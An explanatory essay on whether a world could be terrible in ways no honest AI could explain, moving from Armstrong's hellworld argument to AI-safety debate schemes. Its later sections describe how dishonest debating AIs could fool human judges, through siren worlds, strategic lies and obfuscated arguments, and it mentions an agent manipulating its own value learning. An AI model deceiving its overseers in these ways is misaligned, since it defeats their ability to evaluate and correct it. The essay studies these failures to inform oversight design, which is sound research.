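# The Indescribable Hellworld: Could a World Be Terrible in a Way No One Could Explain to Us?

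## What is an indescribable hellworld, and why did Armstrong ask about one?

An indescribable hellworld is a hypothetical world that is terrible by human values, but in a way that nobody could explain to humans, not even an honest AI far more capable than they are. Stuart Armstrong (2019) asked whether such a world is possible and concluded that it almost certainly is not. His short post, *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, appeared on 29 January 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI safety. Other writers took up his conclusion because it matters to people who have to judge an AI's plans. If he is right, anything terrible in those plans could be explained to them.

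### Judging worlds that nobody can inspect

Suppose an AI draws up possible futures and asks people which of them they would accept. Their answers are one kind of evidence about what humans value, and researchers call it value learning when an AI works out human values from such evidence. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) says that our values seem too complex to program explicitly and that our best hope may be a system that learns them. Armstrong had already found a problem with this approach in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). An agent that acts on some values while it is still learning others has a motive to manipulate the learning process, because it can better satisfy its current values if it never acquires different ones.

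Even an AI that does not interfere with the lesson can learn the wrong thing. A world is enormous, and the person judging it sees only some pictures, a video or a description. John Wentworth, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), gives an example in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). An AI shows him pictures from two worlds, one of which has a genocide under way in an obscure country. Unless the AI already considers the genocide important enough to point out, he will probably miss it and rank the two worlds about equally, although he would prefer the one without it. If a few of the pictures show mass graves, most likely in shots of news broadcasts, he will rank those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. The AI has learned to optimise Wentworth's estimate of the world, but he cares about what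 actually happens in it, including to people he will never meet. He argues that ranking the AI's actions instead of the pictures would not solve the problem, because he cannot foresee everything an action would lead to.

An error in a judge's estimate does limited damage until someone optimises for the estimate. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes what happens then. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Their simplest model is M = G + noise, where G is the true goal and M is the measure, here the judge's score. Choosing the world with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky noise. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, a world that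 scores ten points above average is expected to be only five points better than average.

That would be disappointing, but hardly hellish. Other mechanisms in the paper can do more harm. An extreme score may come from a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds, or another agent with its own goals may exploit the measure. All of this matters more when more power goes into optimising the proxy, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant think it is especially critical for AI.

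The damage also depends on what the proxy omits and how far that can fall. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* works through a case with two good things, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither quantity can go below zero. If we start at x = 3 and y = 3, for a true value of 6, and maximise only happiness because beauty is hard to measure, happiness rises to about 4.25, beauty drops to zero, and true value falls to about 4.25. If we start instead at x = 2 and y = 2, the same policy slightly raises true value, from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty can't fall below zero. A proxy can produce a hellworld only if something it omits can fall very far, as freedom from torture presumably can.

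Before 2019, Armstrong had already taken this line of thought to an extreme with what he called siren worlds, which a search picks out because they look good to human judges, but which may be terrible. In his thought experiment, an evil superintelligence is so tightly constrained that it can only choose which worlds to present, and it must honestly carry out whichever one the humans approve. Because the tests humans can apply to a world are much simpler than the world itself, the AI can still design a terrible world that passes them all, with the misery hidden in parts the tests don't cover. Such worlds exist among the possibilities even if no AI designs them, and an unrestricted search for the best-looking world can find them. Armstrong's remedy was to search less hard, for instance by choosing at random among worlds that people find acceptable, since siren worlds are rare. Abram Demski,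 in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), calls the problem a particularly severe version of Goodhart's law, because even a perfect model of the human judge would not solve it, since it would reproduce the judge's mistakes.

In the indescribable hellworld Armstrong asked about, even an honest AI that knew everything relevant about the world and wanted us to understand could not explain to us why it is bad. Wentworth's world and siren worlds are different, because what is wrong with them can be explained. Wentworth only needs to be told that there is a genocide in the country. Nobody has hidden it from him, but the pictures don't show it. In a siren world, the horror is out of sight by design, or because the search favoured worlds where it is out of sight, but a truthful guide who knew the place could still lead the judge to it and say what it was.

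### Why such a world seems possible

Armstrong defines a hellworld as "a world of very low value according to our value scales". His one example is a world where large numbers of simulated minds are tortured, which he calls mind crimes. The definition doesn't depend on appearance, so a hellworld could seem pleasant to anyone who didn't dig too deep, and could even seem irresistible.

Armstrong's case for indescribable hellworlds is brief. Only a finite set of things can be described to us, because we can take in only so many words in a lifetime. He thinks the set that can be described without fundamentally changing our values is much smaller. He doesn't explain why he adds this restriction, but presumably a listener whose values had changed would no longer be judging by the values in question. It seems that a powerful AI trying to build a hellworld could make its hellish parts too complex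 for any such description. Even without a malicious builder, there is no reason to think that all the worlds we can't describe are good.

Nobody in the comment thread disputed the finite limit, though John Maxwell asked what evidence there was that the second set is "much smaller". A more serious problem is that a finite number of descriptions can cover infinitely many worlds. "Everyone there is in constant agony" is a short sentence, but it is enough to explain why any world where it is true is terrible, however complicated the rest of that world may be. So a world can be far too complex to describe in full and still be bad in a simple way. The argument works only if the badness itself is complex. The imagined builder is meant to supply that complexity, but Armstrong says only that such a builder would seem able to succeed.

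### From description to summary

He then imagines a world, W, and a powerful AI, A, which gives us information about W. A is aligned, friendly, corrigible (open to human correction), or whatever else is needed for it to be on our side. It is also trustworthy, by which Armstrong means that it always speaks to us in a way that increases our understanding. Truthfulness alone would not be enough, since carefully selected true statements can leave a listener worse informed. The condition is demanding by Armstrong's own account, because *How much can value learning be disentangled* says that no boundary separates manipulation from explanation, and in the 2019 post he says he is very sceptical of getting such an AI at all. He needs A in order to rule out ignorance and deceit, so that if the badness of W still can't be conveyed to us, the obstacle must be something about the badness.

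If W is an indescribable hellworld, A cannot describe what is wrong with it, so Armstrong asks whether A could at least summarise it. A could trivially tell us that W is an indescribable hellworld, and we would do well to believe a trustworthy AI that told us so, but we would not learn why. Armstrong is interested in a partial explanation that identifies, at least roughly, the value that W violates and how that value was derived from us. The listener need not follow the workings of W, just as a patient who can't follow the biochemistry of a poison can still learn that it destroys the liver, which is reason enough not to drink it. Armstrong goes on to argue that such a summary must always exist.

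### What the commenters cleared up

A commenter called Dagon reasonably asked for more formal definitions of "describable" and "summarizable". Dagon pointed out that nobody inside a world can describe it in full, because a part cannot contain a complete description of the whole. This is true of excellent worlds as well as terrible ones, so being indescribable in this sense does not distinguish hellworlds from other worlds. "Summarizable" could mean two things. If a summary is just a valuation we can trust, the only question is whether a trustworthy summariser can exist. If it is a selected part of the full description, it may or may not be possible. Dagon suggested mathematical proof as a model. A proof contains the information that shows a result is true, and a reader can check it without trusting whoever found it. Armstrong did not reply, but his own notion falls somewhere between a valuation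 and a proof. An AI that names a value and traces where it came from gives us more than a valuation, but the post does not guarantee that we could check the tracing ourselves.

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, distinguished two kinds of world. Some clash with the values of their own inhabitants and make them suffer. Sotala thought that, given a reasonable definition of suffering, these should be fairly easy to detect by checking for immense amounts of it. Others are hellish only by our standards, such as something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people are generally happy but have given up individuality for superficial pleasures. Sotala thought we would need to understand our own values better to spot such a world, but he doubted that it deserved to be called a hellworld, since it sounded more like a future of low but positive value. Armstrong replied that checking for suffering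 in a deliberately obfuscated world seems hard, and perhaps impossible if a superintelligence has done the obfuscating. Sotala agreed, but said it was still an easier problem than working out human values first and then checking whether a world satisfies them.

Armstrong's reply, though, is about hidden suffering, which is easy enough to explain once someone has found it. Worlds full of suffering are therefore poor candidates for indescribable hellworlds. Worlds that violate a value we can't yet put into words are better candidates, but "hell" may be too strong a word for them. Worlds whose sufferers we fail to recognise fall in between. Armstrong's simulated minds could be among those sufferers, because Sotala's "reasonable definition" would have to specify which computations can be in pain.

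Alexey Turchin took "indescribable" to mean something like "very intense", and asked whether pain has a maximum. If it does, an evil AI would need to construct complex worlds that violate many of our values in the most unpleasant combination, a sort of anti-music. If it doesn't, the AI could keep upgrading human brains to feel more and more pain. Armstrong answered that these hells were described well enough for us to rule them out. Turchin admitted the misunderstanding and gave a better example. Suppose there is a kind of suffering infinitely worse than anything felt on Earth, and it occurs only in beings that cannot report it: animals, young children, patients just before death, or people who lose speech and memory because of the pain. From outside, such a world would look almost exactly like ours, and we might be living in it now. Armstrong agreed that we might be, but pointed out that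 Turchin had just described such a world.

This led him to restate the question. If W is the world we get, and every honest AI fails to tell us how W might be a hellworld, does it follow that W is not one? Turchin objected that examples were then useless, since any example is already an explanation. He was right. Nobody can prove that indescribable hellworlds are possible by producing one, so the case for them has to rest on general considerations such as the limits of description. The word "might" also matters a good deal. Turchin's story describes how a world like ours could be hell, but it gives us no way to find out whether ours is, so an honest AI that offered only the story would leave us nearly as uncertain as before.

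Demski credits Armstrong with what came to be called the "No Indescribable Hellworld hypothesis", the claim that there would always be a way to explain to a human why an option was bad, and therefore that indescribable hellworlds do not exist. "Indescribable" has a stricter meaning here than in the first half of Armstrong's post, where it covered any world whose hellish parts are too complex to describe. Armstrong thought that such worlds seemed possible, but he could consistently hold that what is wrong with them can always at least be summarized. Demski considers the hypothesis neither clearly true nor clearly false, and allows for a weaker version that would protect us only from sufficiently bad options.

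## Can a world violate our values if nobody could ever explain how?

Armstrong's case against indescribable hellworlds rests on where human values come from. Armstrong makes it in a few paragraphs, which come down to six steps:

1. A hellworld is a world that is bad by our values.
2. Our values are underdefined and changeable, so we need some procedure to settle what they are. Without one, the word "hellworld" means nothing.
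3. Any such procedure starts from us, because our values don't exist independently of us.
4. So if W is a hellworld, a procedure that starts from us produces some value that W violates.
5. A, the trustworthy AI, can tell us roughly which value this is and which part of the procedure produced it.
6. A can therefore summarise what is wrong with any hellworld.

Armstrong suggests several procedures. We could pick out the values that stay constant, combine our contradictory values into a consistent whole, or extrapolate what we would value if we knew more and had thought longer. His example of extrapolation is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for basing an AI's goals on what humanity would want under such conditions. Armstrong admits that extrapolated values may be indescribable to us now, but he thinks A could still give us some idea of them and of how they came from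 us. He then supposes instead that W is a hellworld but a superintelligent A can't indicate even approximately which human values W violates. He calls this "almost definitionally impossible", because he can't see what would make the violated values ours.

If we accept that value comes from us, most of these steps are hard to dispute. The doubtful step is the claim that A can always tell us which value W violates and how we came to have it, because a value can come from us through a process we can't understand.

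### How much does a summary have to tell us?

If A's bare statement that W is an indescribable hellworld counts as a summary, Armstrong's conclusion is almost trivial, since it means only that a trustworthy AI that knows W is terrible can tell us so. If a summary has to let us see for ourselves that W is bad, the conclusion is probably false, because Armstrong allows that we may be unable to understand the value involved. The partial explanation he has in mind is somewhere between these two. Such an explanation may always exist, but we might not learn much from it.

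Chess is a useful comparison because people invented all its rules. Computers have solved every ending with up to seven pieces, and in some of them one side can force checkmate, but only after more than 500 moves. Strong players can make little sense of most of these moves. A computer can show that the losing position follows from the rules, but any explanation of why it is lost may have to be nearly as long as the analysis itself. A value that emerges from a long extrapolation could be like this. A could tell us that W violates value V, and that V appears when the procedure resolves a conflict between two values we hold today. Even with that summary, we might have no idea what was so bad about W.

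The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar predicament in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He examines what he calls idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after an idealizing procedure, such as acquiring full information. No human brain could hold that much information, so Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines, with light bouncing between them in enormously complex patterns. The machines are computing something the original Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe admits he can't explain its appeal, but says it is a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. When the original Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is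 "no". The original Joe would rather have a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him gravely that this would be a ridiculous mistake.

Galaxy Joe has arguably given a summary in Armstrong's sense. He has named the value, if only by analogy, and the original Joe knows what procedure produced it. But the original Joe still can't tell whether his successor has discovered something precious or gone wrong. If human values were written down somewhere in the brain, as a robot's goal might be written in its code, he could check whether galaxy Joe still had them. Carlsmith thinks that human values are too jumbled for this, and that on idealizing subjectivism our values just are whatever the right procedure produces. We therefore can't use them to check whether we have the right procedure. Nor is it enough that a procedure starts from us and produces values, since brainwashing does that too.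 The puppies are a missed opportunity rather than a hell, but a galaxy Joe could also condemn a world that we like, and we would have the same difficulty knowing whether to believe him.

Different procedures may also disagree about the same world. Armstrong answers that A could list the plausible ways of formalising our values and say which of them make W a hellworld. If nearly all of them did, we would have good reason to avoid W. If only half did, we would learn that our values are unsettled, but not that W is terrible. Such claims also depend on having a definition. In another exchange under the post, a commenter called William_S asked whether Armstrong would make the same claim about corrigibility, so that whenever a plan was not open to human correction, A could describe how. Armstrong replied, "Given some definition of corrigibility, yes."

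### Silent suffering, unprovable truths and bad art

Turchin proposed a world of beings who suffer unspeakably but cannot report it, and Armstrong replied, "you've just described it to us". This example doesn't threaten the claim that A can name the violated value, since everyone knows that unbearable pain is bad. But it is hard to find out whether the animals in W are feeling such pain. Turchin thought such a world would be indescribable partly because, in his view, most people don't believe in qualia, the felt qualities of experience. He imagined an observer who could feel what any living being feels and would find that world infinitely worse than ours. If A is such an observer, it can tell us what it has found, but if it has to rely on behaviour and brain scans, it may be as ignorant as we are, and W could be a hellworld without any honest AI being able to say so. So if honest AIs report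 nothing wrong with W, Armstrong can conclude that it is safe only if those AIs know all the relevant facts.

Turchin then brought up Gödel's theorem. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with a definite list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Turchin suggested that if an explanation is a kind of proof, a world's badness might be a truth that an AI can't prove. "That's what I'm fearing", Armstrong answered, adding that he was trying to see whether the concept made sense.

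Suppose a simulated mind in W will be in torment until a certain computer program stops. For any sound formal system of this kind, some programs run forever although the system cannot prove that they do. If this program is one of them, the torment will never end, but an AI that relies on the system can't prove this. The AI can still tell us exactly what is wrong with W if the program never stops. Gödel's theorem limits what the AI can establish about W, but gives us no reason to think the AI couldn't say which of our values was at stake.

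Turchin's other example was bad art. He wrote that he knows some pieces are bad but can't explain why in formal language. Armstrong did not respond to this example, though he could have said that formal language is a much stricter standard than his own. A critic who complains that the dialogue is wooden has already given a rough summary. Turchin can also see that the art is bad, so if a world were bad in that way, A would only have to show it to us. A more troubling case is someone with no ear for music, who can't hear what is wrong with a performance and has to take other people's word for it. The original Joe is in much the same position with galaxy Joe.

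The lack of examples is no evidence against indescribable hellworlds because, as Turchin noticed, giving an example would require explaining what was bad about it. Mathematicians can sometimes prove by counting that something exists without being able to give an example. For instance, most strings of a million digits have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. Someone might try to show in the same way that there are more kinds of badness than explanations a human could follow. Armstrong's reply to the simplest version of this argument is that every hellworld has at least one short, true description, which is that our values, as the procedure settles them, rank it very low. But this is hardly more informative than being told that W is an indescribable hellworld.

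### Could a world be excellent and still seem bad to us?

In December 2022, Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment, considered the opposite case in a short post called *No indescribable heavenworlds*. An indescribable heavenworld is an excellent world that seems weird and bad at first, and still seems bad after we have looked closer, thought about it abstractly and built tools to help us inspect it. Steiner was responding to people who worry that judging the future by our present preferences may prevent a utopia that is good in ways no human can comprehend. He thinks this worry is misplaced. If a future is good, he argues, the reasons would make sense to him, at least after some thought or with the help of tools whose reasoning he could follow. If it still seems bad after all that, the most likely explanation is that something has gone wrong.

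Steiner also rejects indescribable hellworlds, and connects them with the open question argument, which is central to G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). In its first chapter, Moore considers the proposal that "good" means "that which we desire to desire". Even if we desire to desire something, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good to desire to desire it. Moore thought a similar question would remain open for any definition, so he concluded that "good" stands for something simple and indefinable.

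According to Steiner, a question is only really open if either answer is possible. Suppose we propose that a world is good if it passes every test that human judgement, cleverness and reflection can devise. Whether such a world is good would then be an open question only if some possible world passed every test and was still bad. That would be an indescribable hellworld, which Steiner regards as something like a reductio of Moore's open question argument. But Moore allowed that whatever we desire to desire may in fact always be good. He argued only that we understand what it means to doubt this, and so must have two different notions in mind. A follower of Moore can therefore agree with Steiner that there are no indescribable hellworlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* reports another objection, that the argument depends on the "paradox of analysis", according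 to which any successful definition will appear uninformative. If a correct definition can nevertheless be informative, a question may feel open even when the definition is right.

Steiner concedes that some worlds could look indescribably bad. There is no single standard for what counts as explainable, a point he connects with his work on Goodhart's law, so a world's badness may be explainable by one standard but not by another. Someone might accept an explanation after a year of study but not after an hour's conversation. He adds that if we remain in doubt about whether a world is bad, there is a limit to how hellish it can be, much as harder choices matter less. This is presumably because a choice is hard when the options are about equally good, so we don't lose much by choosing wrongly. He also thinks a preference that can't influence our choices must be weak.

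Some choices, however, are hard for other reasons. If one of two unlabelled bottles contains poison, it is hard to know which to drink from, and the choice matters a great deal. Steiner could reply that he has already given us every tool for finding out the facts, so any remaining doubt must be about values. But doubt about values can come from a conflict between two strong ones. Someone might find a world wonderful in one respect and an abomination in another, and never decide between them even though a great deal was at stake.

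If Steiner is right, we lose nothing by rejecting worlds we could never come to endorse, because none of them is good by our values. This applies only to worlds we would still reject after all possible reflection and help, and real judges have to stop long before then. A committee with a week to decide could turn down an excellent world because it looked strange.

One commenter objected that almost identical minds could reach opposite verdicts. Suppose people disagree about the simulated people we create in our heads when we imagine talking to a friend. One group decides that these simulated people have moral value and that human minds should be altered to stop producing them. The other group thinks they don't matter and finds the alteration repugnant. The disagreement comes entirely from a gene with a tiny effect on brain chemistry, and each group has a universe to itself. Even after reflection,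 each group would see the other's ideal world as a hell. Neither world is indescribable, since each group can explain what it dislikes about the other's. But the claim that we lose nothing by our own values is less comforting if a slightly different gene would have led us to condemn what we now want to protect.

Another commenter worried that Steiner leaves too little room for moral discovery. Someone who cares only about the amount of fruit on the table will think it stupid to prefer one clean apple to two wormy ones. Once she learns to notice worms, she will say "oops", and it would be closed-minded to assume that we will never have to say it again. This is no problem for Steiner as long as someone can point out the worms, but it would be if detecting them required a new sense.

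Participants also disagreed about whether ethics could be too complicated for us. One argued that physics can be, because it is about something outside us that we may get wrong, whereas our ethical views change because we live and grow, not because we discover objective truths. On this view, it makes no sense to suggest that the true ethics might be too complicated for a human mind. Another replied that we can't choose the digits of pi either. The chess endings support this reply, since people made up the rules and still can't follow some of the consequences.

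### What if value doesn't come from us?

Moral realists would reject Armstrong's argument at an earlier point. They hold that some things are good or bad regardless of what we think of them now or would think after any amount of reflection. A realist can consistently say that a world might be terrible even if no procedure that started from us would ever reveal it. Such a world would not strictly be a hellworld, because Armstrong defines hellworlds by our value scales, but anyone who wants to avoid what is really bad would still want to avoid it. A could tell these people that W goes against this wish, and they would then know that W was bad, but not why.

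Moore was a realist, but his view gives little support to the idea of hidden hells. He thought that everybody is constantly aware of the notion of good, even if they never notice that it differs from other notions. It would take a further argument to show that we cannot recognize some evils, and it is hard to see what evidence could support one. His view also makes inexplicable badness seem less unusual. If goodness is simple, nobody can explain why something is good in itself by breaking goodness down into parts, whether that thing is pleasure or something in a distant future.

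Nick Bostrom argues, without relying on realism, that there may be goods we can't yet appreciate. In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), he compares us to chimpanzees, which lack the brainpower to understand what it is like to be human, and suggests that we may be equally unable to imagine life as a radically enhanced being. He uses the philosopher David Lewis's account of value, on which something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Some posthuman goods might therefore already be among our values, because of our current dispositions, even though we can't fully appreciate them. Presumably there could be evils of the same kind. Whether Bostrom and Steiner disagree depends on how much help Steiner would allow us. If it includes rebuilding our minds until we can appreciate these goods, the goods are describable,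 but only to the beings we would have become. If we have to remain roughly as we are, there may be indescribable heavenworlds after all.

Lewis's account resembles ideal-advisor theories, which define what is good for a person by what a better-informed version of that person would advise. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, discusses Peter Railton's version, on which my good is what I would want myself to want if I could consider my present situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. Connie Rosati made two objections to such theories in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her paper. The first is that I may not care what my advisor cares about. For example, the advisor needs empathy to understand how my bluntness hurts my friends, but if I have none, I may not care about the advisor's wishes. The second is that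 a fully informed advisor may be impossible. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of stubborn insensitivity, the advisor would have to appreciate both from the inside, and someone that changeable might not have a stable enough personality to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove such an advisor impossible, and that her arguments don't apply to theories that require only as much information as the person can absorb. Armstrong's argument is vulnerable to the first objection, since A may correctly trace a value back to us and find that we don't care about it.

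Shemmer proposes a constraint that would bring the advisor closer to Armstrong's trustworthy AI. If the ideal self could not justify a recommendation to the actual self, even in principle, then it is an imposition rather than advice. The actual self need not understand the justification, as long as someone they have good reason to trust could. Suppose my fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. He may want me to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for me to do so just because he wants it. Shemmer concludes, however, that the version of Railton's theory that best respects such limits no longer matches our ordinary idea of well-being. Armstrong's conclusion may have a similar problem. If we refuse to count anything unexplainable as a violation of our values, we guarantee that every violation can be explained, but we might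 leave out some of what is bad for us.

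## If every terrible world can be explained, can humans safely judge what an AI proposes?

Armstrong draws a practical conclusion from his argument under the heading "Trustworthy debate is FAI complete". FAI is short for friendly AI, an AI that reliably acts in our interests, and computer scientists call a problem "complete" when solving it would let them solve a whole class of others. Armstrong reasons that if a trustworthy AI can summarise what is wrong with any hellworld, we can avoid hellworlds by having such an AI take part in debates or play devil's advocate. Presumably we could aim for heaven too. But he thinks anyone who built a corrigible and trustworthy AI would probably have solved friendly AI already.

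In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael rejects a similar argument, that debate makes an AI truthful and that truthfulness is enough because we can ask a truthful AI what the right thing to do is. Michael calls this a motte and bailey, in which people advance a bold claim but defend a more modest one. The objection applies less to Armstrong, who makes the strong assumption that the AI is on our side as well as truthful.

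Without a trustworthy AI, human judges are safe from hellworlds only if a true explanation exists, some AI finds and offers it, and the judges accept it even when another AI offers a persuasive falsehood. The no-indescribable-hellworlds hypothesis guarantees only that the explanation exists. A commenter on Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* pointed out that a flaw may be simple to describe even when a human can't see that the description applies to the case. Another commenter worried that if people ask only how much a policy improves some measure, the AIs may have no reason to mention that it ruins something else.

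The same gap affects Armstrong's answer to William_S, who had asked whether an AI could always describe how a plan escapes human correction. If it can, people have a chance to reject the plan while they still can. They lose that chance if the AI keeps quiet or they don't believe it.

### Paying AIs to object

In December 2020, Demski tried to get useful objections from AIs without having to trust them. He calls an explanation that leads a human judge to reject a proposal a defeater. With a reliable source of defeaters, the judge would reject any proposal that was too terrible. But an AI trained to persuade people that proposals are bad may learn to argue convincingly against almost anything, and we can't independently tell real defeaters from fake ones. Demski therefore adds a second assumption, that bad arguments have defeaters too. He defends it much as Armstrong defends the hypothesis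 about worlds, by asking what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could explain.

In his version of debate, one AI makes a proposal, and then the two AIs take turns. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new argument defeats the previous one, assuming that nothing later will defeat the new one. A player scores +1 for an argument that seems to decisively defeat the previous one, and 0 for conceding or saying something unconvincing. The player whose argument seems defeated gets −2. The debate ends when neither player has more to say, or at random after any turn.

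In Demski's example, a person finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. AI 1 suggests buying a kitten. AI 2 objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so AI 2 gets +1 and AI 1 gets −2. AI 1 replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that the person's health-conscious colleagues would barely touch the donuts. The judge now sides with AI 1, which gets +1 while AI 2 gets −2, and AI 2 concedes. Both finish on −1. If AI 2 had conceded at the start, it would have scored 0.

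Suppose an AI can raise an objection that will convince the judge unless its opponent rebuts it, which happens with probability s. Ignoring later turns, objecting scores 1 − 2s on average and conceding scores 0, so objecting is better only if s is below one half. If it is easy to find an honest rebuttal to a false objection and hard to find a dishonest rebuttal to a true one, the AI will score best by objecting only when its objection is true.

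With a penalty of 1 instead of 2, the objection would be worth 1 − s, which is never less than conceding. Even a lie that the opponent would certainly expose on the next turn would be worth telling, because the debate might end first. If the debate has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each turn, the lie earns 1 point and has a 90 per cent chance of then losing 1 point, for an average gain of 0.1. With a penalty of 2, the same lie loses 0.8 points on average.

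### What if every argument has a convincing answer?

The larger penalty also deters honest objections. If AI 1 dishonestly makes a terrible proposal, AI 2 may know what is wrong with it but expect AI 1 to answer any objection with a convincing lie 60 per cent of the time. Objecting is then worth −0.2, so AI 2 will concede. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the comments. The judge can't treat the silence as a warning, because two honest players would also stop immediately if the proposal were good.

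Vojtech Kovarik had already warned that debaters may go easy on each other when one side's loss is not exactly the other's gain. In ordinary debate, where the judge picks a winner, AI 2 has nothing to lose by objecting. Demski worried that a losing player would then also have nothing to lose by lying, and could keep arguing, hoping to get the last word.

Shah argued more generally that no scoring rule can single out honesty if every argument, honest or not, has an answer that would convince the judge. The players learn from the game only which statements succeed, so if honest statements are as easy to defeat as dishonest ones, the players can't use the game to tell them apart. Honesty may be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by abandoning it alone, but there will be dishonest equilibria too. Demski accepted this for sufficiently smart players. He also conceded that his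 scoring rule helps, at best, under rather strange assumptions that make debate seem bound to fail anyway.

Shah also eventually conceded that Demski's assumptions don't seem to imply factored cognition, the idea that people can verify answers by breaking questions into smaller ones. He had argued that they imply a version in which every correct answer has a tree of subquestions that a human could check step by step. Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato ate two days before he met Socrates. If it was fish, then "fish" is the correct answer, but no argument available to us could establish it, however long the debate. Shah replied that an honest AI should then say that nobody can know. But that answer is not much comfort to someone judging a world if the unknown fact is whether its inhabitants are in agony.

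Demski fell back on the idea that false defeaters may be harder to find than true ones. He thinks it prudent to assume that, for any belief, a human could be persuaded to drop it with the right string of words. But an AI that is already honest would have to learn to lie well all at once during training, because its first clumsy lies would lose points. He admitted that he would find it hard to become confident in this argument's assumptions, and that spelling it out had made him trust debate somewhat less.

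Another commenter imagined a person with a popular-science understanding of quantum mechanics who spends a week talking to two superintelligences before taking a mathematical test. One wants the person to do well and the other wants them to do badly, but the person doesn't know which is which. The commenter expected a poor result, because well-chosen half-truths can easily spoil someone's grasp of a difficult subject. Even if every half-truth had a correction, the person could still fail to recognise it. Demski's fallback therefore works only if true objections are easier for the judge to recognise, as well as easier for the AIs to find.

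### Can a human check the explanation?

Demski returned to the hypothesis in January 2021 in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up to Wentworth's post. He wanted to extend human judgement to options too large for people to evaluate, including siren worlds. He argued that if every bad proposal has an objection that would make a human discard it, then debate is a good way to do this, because it searches systematically for such objections. One commenter added that we rarely need to evaluate a whole world. To choose between two actions, we only need to compare what they would change, and most of what we do has no predictable effect on a stranger in Mumbai. This makes ordinary decisions manageable, but it helps less when an AI proposes to change nearly everything.

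A commenter then asked whether the hypothesis could be related to better-understood questions about computation. We don't know everything that follows from our values, so a world might be indescribable because working out what was wrong with it would take too much reasoning. The commenter wanted an explanation that people could check with limited effort, either a proof or an exchange of questions and answers, that was reasonably short. Such exchanges can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, even if the calculation takes exponentially long.

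The original case for debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues made in 2018, also relies on PSPACE. If each claim in a tree rests on two others, and the tree is thirty levels deep, there are about a billion claims at the bottom, far too many for anyone to check. But if one of them is false, an opponent who knows where it is can lead the judge to it in thirty steps by pointing out the faulty branch at each level, so the judge has to check only that one small claim.

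The commenter also suggested a connection with logical induction, a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Roughly, a reasoner meets the standard if no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount. Someone who misjudged a hellworld forever could be exploited this way, so a reasoner who met the standard should eventually find out what was wrong. But the standard doesn't guarantee when, and the commenter noted that the hellworld might already exist by then.

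Demski agreed with the comparison and said it made him pessimistic about the hypothesis. He thought that humans, given enough time for philosophical reflection, might well point to important features of a world that lie outside PSPACE. He regards debate as an attempt to get by with less than full logical induction. If he is right, debate could miss some violations of our values because checking their explanations would take too long, even if Armstrong is correct that every violation has an explanation.

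### Flaws that neither AI can find

The opponent in the thirty-step debate has to know which branch is faulty. In 2020, Beth Barnes described what can happen when it doesn't, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and a dishonest AI claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent can run a quick test that shows x is not prime but doesn't reveal the factors. Both AIs therefore know that at least one of the ten claims is false, but to find out which, they would have to factor x, and no efficient method for this is known. Whichever range the opponent challenges, the dishonest AI can divide it into smaller ranges and make the same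 claim about each.

An AI could defend a terrible world in the same way, by dividing it into regions and claiming that each is fine. The flaw might be easy to explain, for instance that people are being tortured in a particular city, even if neither AI can find that city. Obfuscated arguments are not confined to number theory, since Barnes also encountered them in experiments with human debaters.

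Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different form of debate, between a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a human can judge directly. At each stage, Alice gains points if she correctly identifies the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she gets the direction wrong.

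Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither player knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and still say that the argument as a whole fails. Alice can't exploit this, because she doesn't know which of his probabilities to challenge as too low or too high. Bob therefore doesn't have to find the flaw, as long as his probabilities reflect his uncertainty about where it is.

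The paper proves that an honest Alice can secure a positive average score against any Bob, provided she knows the answers to her smaller claims and her argument is stable. It also proves that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can limit her gain from lying to an amount that he can make as small as he likes with more computation. Bob may need much more computing power if Alice makes many claims at once, because the bound on his effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each stage. This factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten.

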